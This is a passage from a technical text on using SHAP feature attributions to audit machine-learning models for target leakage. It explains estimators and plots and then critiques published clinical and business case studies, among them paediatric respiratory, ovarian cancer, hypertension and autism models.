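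In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model used.

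In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen et al. argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values are right in general. In a loan model, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, since some features in the conditional ranking had little effect on the model's output. They also simulated data in which 40 of 1,000 genes determined drug response, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. There, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

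An auditor usually wants to know which columns a particular model relies on, and marginal SHAP shows this. Conditional SHAP helps find other columns that contain the same information as a leaked column and that the model might use if someone deleted it. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional SHAP for detecting when a model reconstructs a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, although they add that simpler checks, such as correlations, can do this too.

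With marginal filling, some of the composite rows describe impossible patients, such as one with a code for brain death and a normal consciousness score. The training data contained no such rows, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but it still enters the average.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

A model with 39 features has about 550 billion possible sets *S*, too many to evaluate. KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper, works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It samples sets, fills in the missing columns for each, and records the average output. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this average based on which features were in the set. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

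The regression gives a set of size *s* the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*) ],

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set containing one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. The very small and very large sets count most because they show most directly what one feature does alone, or what the model loses without it. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the values to add up to the prediction.

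Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that KernelSHAP draws missing values from their marginal distribution, so it in effect computes SHAP values with marginal expectations.

TreeSHAP is much faster but works only on decision trees and combinations of them. Lundberg and colleagues described it in a 2019 preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees*, published the next year as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. TreeSHAP is faster because it follows all the sets of features down each tree together instead of running the model once per set. The computation for each tree grows with the square of the tree's depth, whereas the direct method's computation doubles with every added feature.

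TreeSHAP has two versions. The path-dependent version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an omitted feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), its values match neither marginal nor conditional SHAP, and they depend on how the tree is built as well as on what it predicts. The interventional version uses a background data set and estimates marginal SHAP, so two models with identical outputs get identical values.

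Data from an example in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) illustrate the difference between path-dependent and interventional SHAP. Of 2,500 rows, 1,500 have high values of both *x*₁ and *x*₂, 250 have a high value of *x*₁ only, 250 of *x*₂ only, and 500 of neither. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if both values are high and 0 otherwise. It can split on either feature first. For a row with two high values, the path-dependent version gives 0.28 to the feature at the top of the tree and 0.12 to the other. The interventional version gives 0.20 to each, regardless of which is at the top. An auditor should therefore check which version the software ran. In the SHAP library, the `feature_perturbation` setting controls this.

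### How closely the estimates match a known answer

The true feature importances of most black-box models are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether an estimate is accurate. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) applied the estimators to an explainable boosting machine, whose importances can be calculated exactly, so the estimates could be checked. The model used answers from 442,067 respondents to an American health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack.

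They compared each estimated feature ranking with the exact one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

| Method and number of samples | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, any number tested | about 0.626 | 81% |

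LIME is an older method that fits a simple linear model to the black box's behavior near one patient. More samples did not improve it. Its ten highest-ranked features had a Jaccard overlap (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list) of 0.45 with the true top ten. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of the top ten wrong, but two lists of ten with that overlap share about six features, so about four were wrong.

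They also ran TreeSHAP on a separate boosted-tree model trained on the same data and compared its feature importances with those from the explainable boosting machine. The agreement leveled off at 0.884, even with 10,000 samples. This result is harder to interpret because two models with similar accuracy can rely on somewhat different features.

These results are better for KernelSHAP than they may look, because Kendall's τ counts a swap between the 30th and 31st features as heavily as one between the first and second, and an auditor cares mainly about the top of the list. But the test measured how well the methods reproduce importances, not how often someone using them finds a leak. It also covered only one data set.

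Different attribution methods can disagree much more than this. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Readers searching this literature should know that Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use "label leakage" for a fault of explanations, which can themselves give away the class they were computed for, rather than for leaked inputs.)

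### Reading the ranking and the plots

SHAP produces one value for every feature of every patient. Auditors usually rank features by mean absolute SHAP, which is the average of a feature's SHAP values over all patients, ignoring their signs.

A linear model with marginal filling needs no sampling, because a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value, *w*(*x* − E[*x*]). The leaked flag has a weight of 4 and an average of 0.1. Its SHAP value is 4 × (1 − 0.1) = +3.6 for patients who have the flag and 4 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.4 for those who do not. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.1 × 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.72.

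More generally, a flag with weight *w* in a fraction *p* of rows has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2*wp*(1 − *p*). If the same flag appeared in only 1% of rows, that value would be 0.08. The flag would have the same weight in the model, and its SHAP value would be +3.96 for the patients who had it, but an ordinary age term with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.30 would rank well above it.

The summary plot, or beeswarm plot, shows every patient, so it can reveal a rare leaked flag that a bar chart of averages would hide. Each feature has its own row, and each dot in the row is one patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its color shows whether the patient's value for the feature is high or low. A common leaked flag produces two tight clusters of opposite colors, while a rare one produces a dense clump near zero and a few dots far to the right.

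A dependence plot shows each patient as a dot, with a single feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the model is additive with no pair terms and the auditor uses marginal filling, the dots trace the feature's shape function exactly. The warning signs from the pneumonia model, such as a wrong sign or a jump at a round number, therefore apply here too. In other models, patients with the same value can have different SHAP values because the feature interacts with others. In a mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees*, high systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Lundberg and colleagues made this visible by coloring the dots by age.

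### The audit in order

**Training.** The auditor can examine the finished model or quickly train a rough one on all the candidate columns. A rough model can reveal a leak before anyone spends months tuning, but its SHAP values describe only that model, and the final one may use other columns. The learning algorithm also affects how visible a leak is because, as with additive models, it determines how near-copies of a column share the weight. Filling missing values with an average before training makes it harder to see whether the model used the fact that they were missing. Leaving them blank, if the algorithm allows it, or adding a column that marks them keeps this visible.

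For a yes-or-no outcome, SHAP can explain either the probability or the log-odds. Log-odds are often easier to use in an audit, because a leaked flag in an additive model then has the same effect on everyone.

The auditor also has to choose the background rows and the rows to explain. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues tested this choice on a neural network that predicted death from 21 measurements, using data from 44,918 intensive care patients, 8.8% of whom died. With a random background sample, the summary plot had 14 points that did not fit their feature's general trend. When half of the background patients had died, only three remained. Balancing the explained patients in the same way corrected two more. The last was a patient with very high chloride, which Liu and colleagues judged to be a true outlier.

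The most and least important features stayed roughly the same, but others changed rank. Models built from the top features of the balanced ranking generally predicted better than those built from the original ranking. However, Liu and colleagues classed points as odd if they broke a trend, without comparing them with a known answer. In a leakage audit, such a point may be the best lead available, so it seems wise to look at the unbalanced plot before discarding it.

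Balancing also changes the scores. If the leaked flag is more common among deaths, it might appear in 40% of rows in a balanced sample instead of 10%. Its mean absolute SHAP would then rise from 0.72 to 2 × 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.92, with no change in the model. Scores from two audits are comparable only if both used similar rows. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, arguing that the numbers mean little without the assumptions behind them.

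Auditors usually rank features by mean absolute SHAP value, but they can also rank them by the largest value for any single patient, which catches rare flags that the average misses. This second list is noisier because one unusual patient can put a feature at the top. Auditors must also choose how far down the list to read. Stopping at the top ten or twenty features is sensible when there are thousands of columns, but it risks missing a leak that is spread over several of them.

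**Grouping related features.** Suppose the database contains eight identical copies of the leaked flag and the model divides the weight of 4 equally among them. A standard penalty on the sum of squared weights encourages this split, since eight weights of 0.5 have a sum of squares of 2, compared with 16 for one weight of 4. The predictions stay the same, but the feature ranking changes because each copy carries only one-eighth of the original weight.

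| Feature | SHAP when present | SHAP when absent | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The flag as a single column | +3.60 | −0.40 | 0.72 |
| Age | | | 0.30 |
| Each of eight identical columns | +0.45 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| The eight columns as a group | +3.60 | −0.40 | 0.72 |

Each copy now has a weight of 0.5, so it scores 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09. In an ungrouped list, age ranks first with 0.30, so an auditor might conclude that the model depends mainly on age. To avoid this mistake, the auditor adds the eight copies' SHAP values for each patient, takes the absolute value of the total, and averages over patients, which gives the group a score of 0.72.

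Exact copies are rare, but hospital databases contain many columns that overlap heavily, such as a palliative-care code, a do-not-resuscitate order and a transfer to a hospice. Conditional SHAP would not help. It gives each of eight identical columns 0.09, even if the model uses only one, because any of them reveals the rest.

Adding the SHAP values before or after taking absolute values can change the group's total. In the example, both methods give 0.72 because all eight columns' values have the same sign. But if two columns contribute +2 and −2 for the same patient, their sum is 0 and the group has no net effect on that prediction, while their absolute values add up to 4.

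There is no single right way to group columns. Correlations are easy to compute but can miss columns that leak the same event in different patients. Grouping by medical meaning needs a clinician. Grouping by source may be most useful for a leakage audit. For example, the columns that the billing department enters after discharge belong together because they share a timing problem. A large group can score high even if all its columns are harmless, since 100 columns scoring 0.01 each can add up to 1.0 if they all push the prediction the same way. A high group score is therefore only a reason to check the individual columns.

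A feature or group of features that accounts for far more of the total attribution than any other is worth checking for leakage, especially if a doctor would not have expected it to matter so much. No fixed share separates a leak from a strong legitimate predictor. Age, for example, can reasonably dominate a model of death over the next ten years. Whether a feature's dominance is surprising depends on the outcome and on what people know about it at prediction time.

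**Near-separation** occurs when one value of a feature almost determines the outcome. A weight of 4 on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds by about 55, which raises a patient's risk from 5% to 74%. Penalties and early stopping keep a model from giving a column as much weight as the data would support, so a moderate SHAP value does not rule out near-separation. The auditor can check by counting how many patients with each value had the outcome. This takes seconds and does not require SHAP, but when there are thousands of columns, ranking them by SHAP value helps the auditor decide where to start.

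SHAP can help detect informative missingness, where the absence of a value predicts the outcome. For example, patients who die in hospital have no discharge weight, so a blank in that column reveals the outcome, while the recorded weights may predict almost nothing. In a dependence plot, the recorded weights would lie near a flat line and the blanks would sit at a very different height. The software may not draw the blanks, however, so it is safer to tabulate the SHAP values separately for blank and filled rows. A strong effect of blanks is not always a leak, since staff may have decided to skip a test before the prediction time.

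The audit produces a list of columns or groups, each with its score, the direction of its effect and the reason for suspicion. The next step is to find out when and why each value entered the database, which SHAP cannot show.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to automate more of the process. Its system predicts from clinical text whether a patient will leave hospital the next day. It combines SHAP with strict time limits on the inputs, and masks words that look like leaks before training the final model. The study did not compare this with masking random words, so it is unclear whether any change in results came from finding the right ones. The model might also use the mask symbols as a clue, since their positions show where the suspicious words were.

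### Monitoring a model's errors over time

SHAP can also divide up a model's error instead of its prediction. Once the outcome is known, SHAP can show how much each feature raised or lowered the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. A negative value means the feature improved the prediction. Plotting these values by date produces a separate monitoring chart for each feature.

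Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this in *Explainable AI for Trees* with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They trained it on one year of records and simulated its use over the next three. Partway through the simulation, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a typical data pipeline mistake. The swap was not visible in the model's overall loss, but the chart for the room 6 feature clearly showed when the swap began, because the feature suddenly started to make predictions worse.

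The charts exposed two problems besides the one planted fault. Errors linked to the general anesthesia feature spiked soon after the simulated deployment began, and the researchers traced them to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic record system. The atrial fibrillation feature improved predictions at first but gradually became less useful and eventually made them worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for this heart rhythm disorder took.

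The room swap is the clearest evidence because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But it tested only one fault, and they knew which chart to check. With thousands of features, some charts will jump by chance, and the demonstration doesn't measure how many false alarms a hospital would have to investigate.

Loss charts also need outcomes, which may arrive months later, so other researchers track attributions instead. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* used TreeSHAP to follow changes in a model of emergency admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops the idea for settings where outcomes are unavailable. These methods can show that a model has started to use its inputs differently, but not whether its predictions have become worse.

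None of the three problems in the hospital demonstration was target leakage. In principle, a leaked column should be recognizable in the chart because it lowers the loss on archived records but stops helping once the model runs on live patients, for whom the column is still empty. This works only if the hospital saves the inputs exactly as the model received them. If the monitoring software instead reads those patients' records from the database after the column has been filled in, the chart won't show the leak.

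## Outcome proxies that attribution exposed in health models

Several research teams report that SHAP or a similar ranking helped them find an outcome proxy in a clinical model. Their papers don't always make clear whether they suspected the proxy before they saw the ranking. A study of children's respiratory disease gives one of the clearer accounts. The researchers took precautions against leakage, then found from SHAP values that they had missed a leaking column.

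### The chest examination in a model of children's respiratory disease

In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of 1,121 children admitted to an Indian hospital between 2015 and 2021. The models classified each child's illness as wheeze (47.3% of cases), upper respiratory tract infection, bronchopneumonia or bronchitis (4.7%). Each record combined measurements, such as oxygen saturation, with doctors' free-text notes on the child's history and examination. The researchers turned each term in the notes into a numerical feature that is larger when the term is frequent in that record and rare in others.

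The researchers expected the notes to reveal some diagnoses, so they replaced words such as "wheeze" and "bronchitis" with a neutral placeholder. They then trained a random forest and ranked its features by mean absolute SHAP value. The column recording the doctor's respiratory examination scored unusually high. When they read it, they found phrases such as "wheeze present" and "bronchial breath sounds." They deleted the column before training the final models.

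By this account, the researchers first noticed the problem through attribution, then explained it by reading the text. It is puzzling that "wheeze" appeared at all, because the placeholder should already have replaced it. The word list may have missed some entries, or the researchers may have gone back to the original notes. The placeholder could also have been a clue, since its presence in the chest examination would indicate that the doctor had written a diagnostic word there. Shetty and colleagues eventually set the software to ignore the placeholder, which would have removed that clue.

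The paper gives no results for a model that includes the column, so readers can't tell how much it raised the scores. Without it, the random forest classified 85.8% of the 225 test children correctly. Removing all the remaining text lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but this drop measures the value of that text, not of the column.

Whether the examination column was a leak is debatable. A doctor listens to a child's chest before making a diagnosis, so a model that runs after the examination could legitimately use what the doctor heard. Such a model would be almost no use for predicting wheeze, because the doctor would already have recorded it. But breath sounds can also help distinguish pneumonia from a cold, and a diagnostic aid ought to use that kind of evidence.

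If a nurse ran the model when the child arrived, the examination would be a leak for all four diagnoses, and so would the blood tests and the throat examination, which the researchers kept. Shetty and colleagues do not specify a prediction time. They removed timestamps to protect privacy, so the data set doesn't include when each value became available.

Deleting the whole column may have hurt the models' performance. The final models recognized only 18% to 27% of bronchitis cases, which is two or three of the roughly 11 in the test set, and mistook most of the rest for upper respiratory infections. Shetty and colleagues suggest that future models might give more weight to what doctors hear through the stethoscope, but those findings were presumably in the deleted column.

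The paper's formula for filling in missing values may describe a second leak. It replaces a missing measurement with the average among children who have the same diagnosis:

*x*ᵢⱼ = mean(*x*ⱼ | *y* = *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is child *i*'s missing value for feature *j*, and *y*ᵢ is that child's diagnosis. If the average blood bicarbonate level were 20.1 among children with wheeze and 22.4 among those with bronchopneumonia, every child with wheeze who did not have the test would get exactly 20.1, and a decision tree could learn that 20.1 means wheeze. Shetty and colleagues say that they computed the averages from training data only, but this would not prevent the leak, because choosing which average to fill in for a child requires knowing the diagnosis.

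Bicarbonate was among the most influential features in the final model, and the final models still separated wheeze from the other diagnoses almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.986 and 0.998. A leak through the filled-in values could produce both results, but so could real differences between the diseases. The possible leak is inferred only from the formula, which may be a misprint because the accompanying text describes ordinary averages. The code, which the researchers offer on request, would settle the question. A dependence plot for bicarbonate would also help, because the filled-in values would form a vertical stack of dots at each diagnosis's average.

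### Two accounts of how an ovarian cancer model lost its leaks

Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026), in *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, aimed to identify women at risk of ovarian cancer before diagnosis. They used data from PLCO, an American trial of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. Of the 78,209 women in their data, 518 had ovarian cancer. They kept these women, randomly selected 518 without the disease, and held back a fifth of the combined group for testing.

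The researchers removed eight columns that would not be available before a diagnosis, including whether the woman had died, how many days passed before she died or left the study, and her age at her first cancer diagnosis. The paper gives two accounts of how they found these columns. In one, the columns showed unusually high predictive power "during preliminary feature selection and explainability analysis." In the other, the researchers identified and removed them before any model training or feature selection.

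The two accounts cannot both be literally true, since an explainability analysis needs a trained model. The researchers most likely ran an earlier round of modeling that they did not publish. They mention previous experiments with higher accuracy but show neither the scores nor the attributions, so it is unclear whether they first found the leakage through attribution. The column names alone could have been enough to reveal it, since one of the eight is called `is_dead`.

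Without the eight columns, the best model classified 76.4% of the 208 women in the test set correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.84. SHAP then ranked the column `ph_ovar_sqx` first. Randomly shuffling this column's values lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the next most important column. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi took this as evidence that questionnaires about gynecological history are useful for predicting risk.

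Their table of definitions suggests another explanation, that `ph_ovar_sqx` may leak the outcome. The column records whether a woman had already had ovarian, fallopian tube or primary peritoneal cancer when she entered the analysis of a supplementary questionnaire. Another column gives the number of days between her random assignment in the trial and that questionnaire. If a woman developed ovarian cancer during that interval, `ph_ovar_sqx` would record the diagnosis that the model was supposed to predict.

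Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi classed the column as free of leakage because the history it records came before the questionnaire. But the information in a fair input must come before the diagnosis that the model predicts. The paper does not show how many of the 518 women, if any, were diagnosed between joining the trial and answering the questionnaire, so leakage is possible but not established. Comparing the diagnosis and questionnaire dates for each woman with a positive entry would settle it.

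The researchers also said that the absence of death or follow-up columns near the top of the ranking proved that the model relied on information from before diagnosis. That conclusion doesn't follow, because they had already removed those columns. The column that most needed checking ranked first by SHAP, but they interpreted its importance as a medical finding.

In another study of ovarian cancer risk, researchers suspected leakage from the models' scores alone, without using attribution. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* reports AUROCs between 0.9999 and 1.0 for four of five standard models trained on every numeric column. The researchers considered this implausible for such a varied disease and inferred that some columns recorded administrative details or later events. When they restricted the inputs to an audited panel of biomarkers,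 the AUROC fell to about 0.70. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate columns, since the panel was much narrower.

### Blood-pressure drugs in a model of future hypertension

Critics can sometimes find a leak in a published model from its list of important features, without access to the data. They did so with a hypertension model that had blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, built the model to predict which patients would first be diagnosed with hypertension in the following calendar year. Their data came from a network of hospitals and clinics covering almost 95% of Maine's population.

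The model was trained on the 2013 records of 823,627 patients and tested on the 2014 records of 680,810, of whom 60,065 (8.8%) received a diagnosis in 2015. The AUROC was 0.917 for the training patients and 0.870 for the test patients. The algorithm, a form of boosted trees, selected 169 of 15,280 features, and 98 of the selected features were prescriptions.

Ye and colleagues excluded anyone with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, but their exclusion rules did not mention patients already taking drugs for it. Their discussion of the important features focused on age, diabetes, heart disease, mental illness and social conditions, and they listed the most important features in an appendix.

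Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues pointed out that five of the top six features on that list were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all popular drugs for high blood pressure. Many patients taking them may already have had hypertension that nobody had entered as a diagnosis. For these patients, the model would be predicting when the diagnosis would be recorded. The critics could see this from the ranked list and their knowledge of what the drugs treat, without a SHAP plot.

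The list does not show how much the drugs raised the AUROC. Doctors also prescribe some of them for heart failure, angina or kidney disease, so not everyone taking them had hypertension. Age contributed much of the model's accuracy too. Among patients aged 65 or over, who differ less in age, the AUROC was only 0.744. Measuring the effect of the leak would require excluding patients already taking these drugs, then retraining and retesting the model.

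The critics asked Ye and colleagues to publish a new AUROC after dealing with the problem. The journal invited the corresponding author to reply, but received no response. The critics submitted their letter in May 2018, about three months after the original paper appeared, but the journal did not publish it until February 2021. Ye and colleagues had reported in the original paper that the model was already in use in Maine.

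To show how large such an effect can be, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues used different data to predict which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. They included mechanical ventilation among the inputs, although patients usually go on a ventilator only after entering intensive care. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 0.49 to 0.17. They chose this column because they knew it was a leak, so the experiment shows how much a leak can inflate performance but doesn't test a way to find one.

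They also argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that researchers need an account of how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. Their own criticism is consistent with this, because the importance list showed them where to look, but they had to recognize the drug names to understand what was wrong.

### Autism labels calculated from the model's inputs

In some data sets, the label is calculated from other columns. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, examined two public data sets that researchers have used to build models for detecting autism, often with reported accuracies above 95%. One covers 1,054 toddlers whose parents answered a ten-question screening test, Q-CHAT-10. The other covers 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults, with answers to a related test, AQ-10. In both, the label comes from the test score, not from a clinician's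 diagnosis.

Ben Ammar and Karamti demonstrated the leak by counting the labels on each side of a cutoff score. All 728 toddlers who scored above 3 had a positive label, and the other 326 all had a negative one. In the AQ-10 data, nobody who scored below 6 had a positive label. Of the 2,880 people who scored 6 or more, 1,804 had a positive label and 1,076 a negative one, so they call the AQ-10 rule approximate.

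The AQ-10 rule may be exact but use a higher cutoff. Several models that had the score among their inputs classified the combined data perfectly, which they could hardly have done if the 1,076 negative labels were unpredictable. If the true cutoff were 7, for example, people who scored exactly 6 would appear as exceptions, and all the exceptions would be in the same direction, as they are in the researchers' count. Tabulating the labels by score would show whether this is right.

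The researchers then compared models with different inputs. The demographic inputs were age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism. The table gives results for the best model on the combined data, followed by the researchers' later checks on the demographic model.

| Inputs and data | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Score, ten answers and demographics | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and demographics | 0.946 |
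| Demographics only | 0.766 |
| Demographics without age group | 0.694 |
| Demographics without age or age group | 0.536 |
| Demographics only, Q-CHAT-10 data | 0.615 |
| Demographics only, AQ-10 data | 0.733 |

Removing the score does little to fix the leak, because the score comes from the ten answers. In a model that uses the answers but not the score, SHAP would probably spread the importance over ten columns, each of which looks like a reasonable symptom to ask about. An auditor would have to know how the data set's creator made the label to see that these columns leak it.

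Ben Ammar and Karamti used SHAP only on the demographic model, where it helped them find a different fault. Age and age group were by far the most important features. They noticed that the "toddler" group occurs only in the Q-CHAT-10 data, where 69% of labels are positive, compared with about 30% in the AQ-10 data. A model could therefore use age to infer which test a person had taken and base its predictions on that test's rate of positive labels.

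In the published counts, toddlers make up 728 of the 2,532 positive records (28.8%) but only 326 of the 4,597 negative ones (7.1%). A model given only the source data set of each record would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.288 − 0.071) / 2, or about 0.61.

The later checks supported the researchers' suspicion. Without either age feature, the AUROC fell almost to the level of guessing. The AUROC was also lower within each data set, where the model could not benefit from the difference between the tests, than in the combined data. Ben Ammar and Karamti therefore treat 0.766 as an inflated estimate. The inflation is an artifact of combining two data sets, not target leakage in the strict sense, because age is available before anyone takes the test.

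Replacing a calculated label can introduce a similar problem. *SHAP-based interpretable machine learning for Parkinson's disease severity prediction* found possible leakage from features belonging to UPDRS, a standard rating scale for the disease, then replaced the severity label and ran SHAP on the new version. Under the new label, a patient counts as severe if they meet at least three of five criteria, including a gait speed below 0.8 meters per second, a serum dopamine level below 30 ng/mL and an age over 70. The new label does not depend on UPDRS, but it is still calculated from recorded measurements. If the model kept those measurements as inputs, it could learn the new rule just as easily.

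### Treatments and staff decisions in hospital models

SHAP can give a high rank to a column that records what hospital staff decided or wrote down, but researchers often already suspect such a column because they know how hospitals work.

The model in *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* used European injury records to identify patients with a documented history of self-harm. One of its most influential SHAP features was a field for the risk factor behind the current injury, which staff recorded during the same visit as the label. The researchers called this circularity rather than technical leakage. Removing the field lowered the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.765.

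SHAP was more informative when the researchers compared two versions of the model. In the main version, the negative group included patients whose history of self-harm was unknown, and one of the ten most important features was a risk factor of "unspecified." When the researchers kept only the 8,638 patients with a known history, that feature dropped out of the top ten, and the two versions shared only four of their ten most important features. Staff who leave one field unspecified may well leave others blank, so the main model had probably learned something about how thoroughly staff fill in forms. The AUROC for patients with a known history was higher, at 0.846, so the incomplete records had not just inflated the score.

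*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* used SHAP to examine a leak that the researchers already suspected. Of the 1,956 spine operations in the data, 438 led to discharge the next day. SHAP showed that the discharge model relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc," despite the time limits on the notes. The system masked a word with high SHAP importance only if it was also on a list of discharge terms that the researchers had drawn up in advance.

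Masking these words before retraining did not consistently change the AUROC. The model identified fewer of the next-day discharges, but its probabilities matched the actual discharge rates more closely. As with the children's chest examinations, some of the masked text may have been legitimate. If a surgeon writes "likely home tomorrow" on the day of the operation, the note is available that evening, so the model can use it without breaking the time rule. However, staff then learn little from the prediction beyond what they have already decided.

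The time filter may have created a leak that the word list could not catch. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they excluded notes written on or after the day before discharge. Under that rule, a patient who stayed six days could have notes from several days after the operation, and any mention of the third day would show that the patient had not gone home the day after surgery. Elsewhere the researchers say they used notes only from the day of surgery, so they may have applied a stricter rule than this one.

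Researchers can also see a suspicious feature at the top of a SHAP plot and accept it. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* describes models that predict death in intensive care. Breathing support dominated the SHAP values in the version that included it, and the researchers considered this clinically coherent because sicker patients need more support. That is reasonable if the column records the support a patient was receiving at the prediction time. If it includes support that staff started later, the column partly records the patient's decline toward death.

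To check for leakage, they shuffled the outcome labels at random and repeated the evaluation. The AUROC fell to 0.548, close to guessing, and they took this as evidence against systematic leakage. Shuffling can reveal some errors in the evaluation procedure, but it can't detect an outcome proxy. Suppose a column contains a 1 for every patient who died and a 0 for everyone else. Shuffling the labels breaks their match with the column, so the AUROC falls to about 0.5, just as it would with harmless columns. The reported result also came from a different version of the model from the one in which breathing support dominated.

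Examining groups of patients can be more useful than ranking features. *Tempo* (2025) presents a tool that helps data scientists and medical experts define prediction tasks together. Two experts in medical data analysis used it to examine a model that predicted whether patients with sepsis would receive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, within the next eight hours. One concluded that the model had little clinical value because its predictions depended heavily on earlier treatment, which doctors would already know about.

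This expert excluded patients who had received vasopressors in the previous eight hours. The other kept only moments at which the patient had never received them, which produced slightly higher accuracy. Both experts narrowed the cases the model covered so that it would predict the start of treatment rather than its continuation. They extensively used a display that describes subgroups of patients with simple rules. One comment was that these rules were "much better than a variable importance plot."

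Other teams removed suspect columns because of what they knew about the disease or the records. *Early mortality risk prediction in critically ill patients with liver cancer* excluded discharge disposition, which says where a patient went on leaving the hospital, before producing its published SHAP ranking. *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis* tested the effect of antibiotics, pneumonia and a standard organ failure score by removing each input in turn, then all three together, and repeating the whole modeling procedure each time. The team chose these inputs because all three relate to how doctors manage sepsis, not because of a SHAP plot.

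Removing the obvious proxies can leave less obvious ones in the model. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease Using Interpretable Regression* reports a second analysis without two strong predictors of death, palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. The AUROC fell to 0.806 for logistic regression and 0.811 for boosted trees. The researchers suggest that the restricted model may be better for assessing risk earlier in a stay, while the full model may be more useful for planning care with patients and families.

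Acute respiratory failure and sepsis were among the restricted model's most important features by SHAP. Both can develop days after a patient arrives. If these features came from final diagnosis codes, as in Ramadan and colleagues' model, even the restricted model would contain leaks when used early in a stay.

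## Leaks in industry and competition data

Business tables, like hospital archives, often show how things stood after the outcome. A customer database may keep only the latest value of each field, overwriting earlier ones. Data-mining competitions have introduced other leaks, because organizers who tried to hide the answer sometimes left traces of it in the data.

### How later information gets into business tables

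In *Data Science Fails* (2019), a blog post from DataRobot, which sells modeling software, Colin Priest describes one of his own projects. He was helping a bank sell insurance to its customers, and suggested using the number of products each customer had bought before each past marketing campaign as a predictor. The bank's IT department supplied the data. The model predicted ten times the response rate of earlier campaigns, but the data scientist who built it was suspicious because so much of its predictive power came from the product count. IT assured the team that the definition was correct, so the campaign went ahead, but its response rate was lower than in the past.

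The team then discovered that IT had supplied each customer's current product count because the historical one was too hard to retrieve. The current count included any insurance bought in the earlier campaigns, so a customer with a count of one could not have responded to them. The team had first suspected a leak when it saw which feature the model relied on. Its provenance review missed the leak because the team accepted a general assurance instead of checking the date of each count.

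Some overwritten fields look harmless. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a collection of public credit-default data sets from the firm zypl.ai, describes one in data on loans to small American businesses. The field is the loan's term, which is normally known when the lender approves the loan. In this table, 3.6% of loans whose term was a multiple of 12 months ended in default, compared with 87.7% of the others. Loans that ran their full course kept a term in whole years, so the lender's system probably replaced the term of a failed loan with the number of months it had lasted. A high SHAP rank for loan term would not look suspicious, but a dependence plot might reveal the leak, because the dots at 48, 60 and 72 months should sit well below their neighbors.

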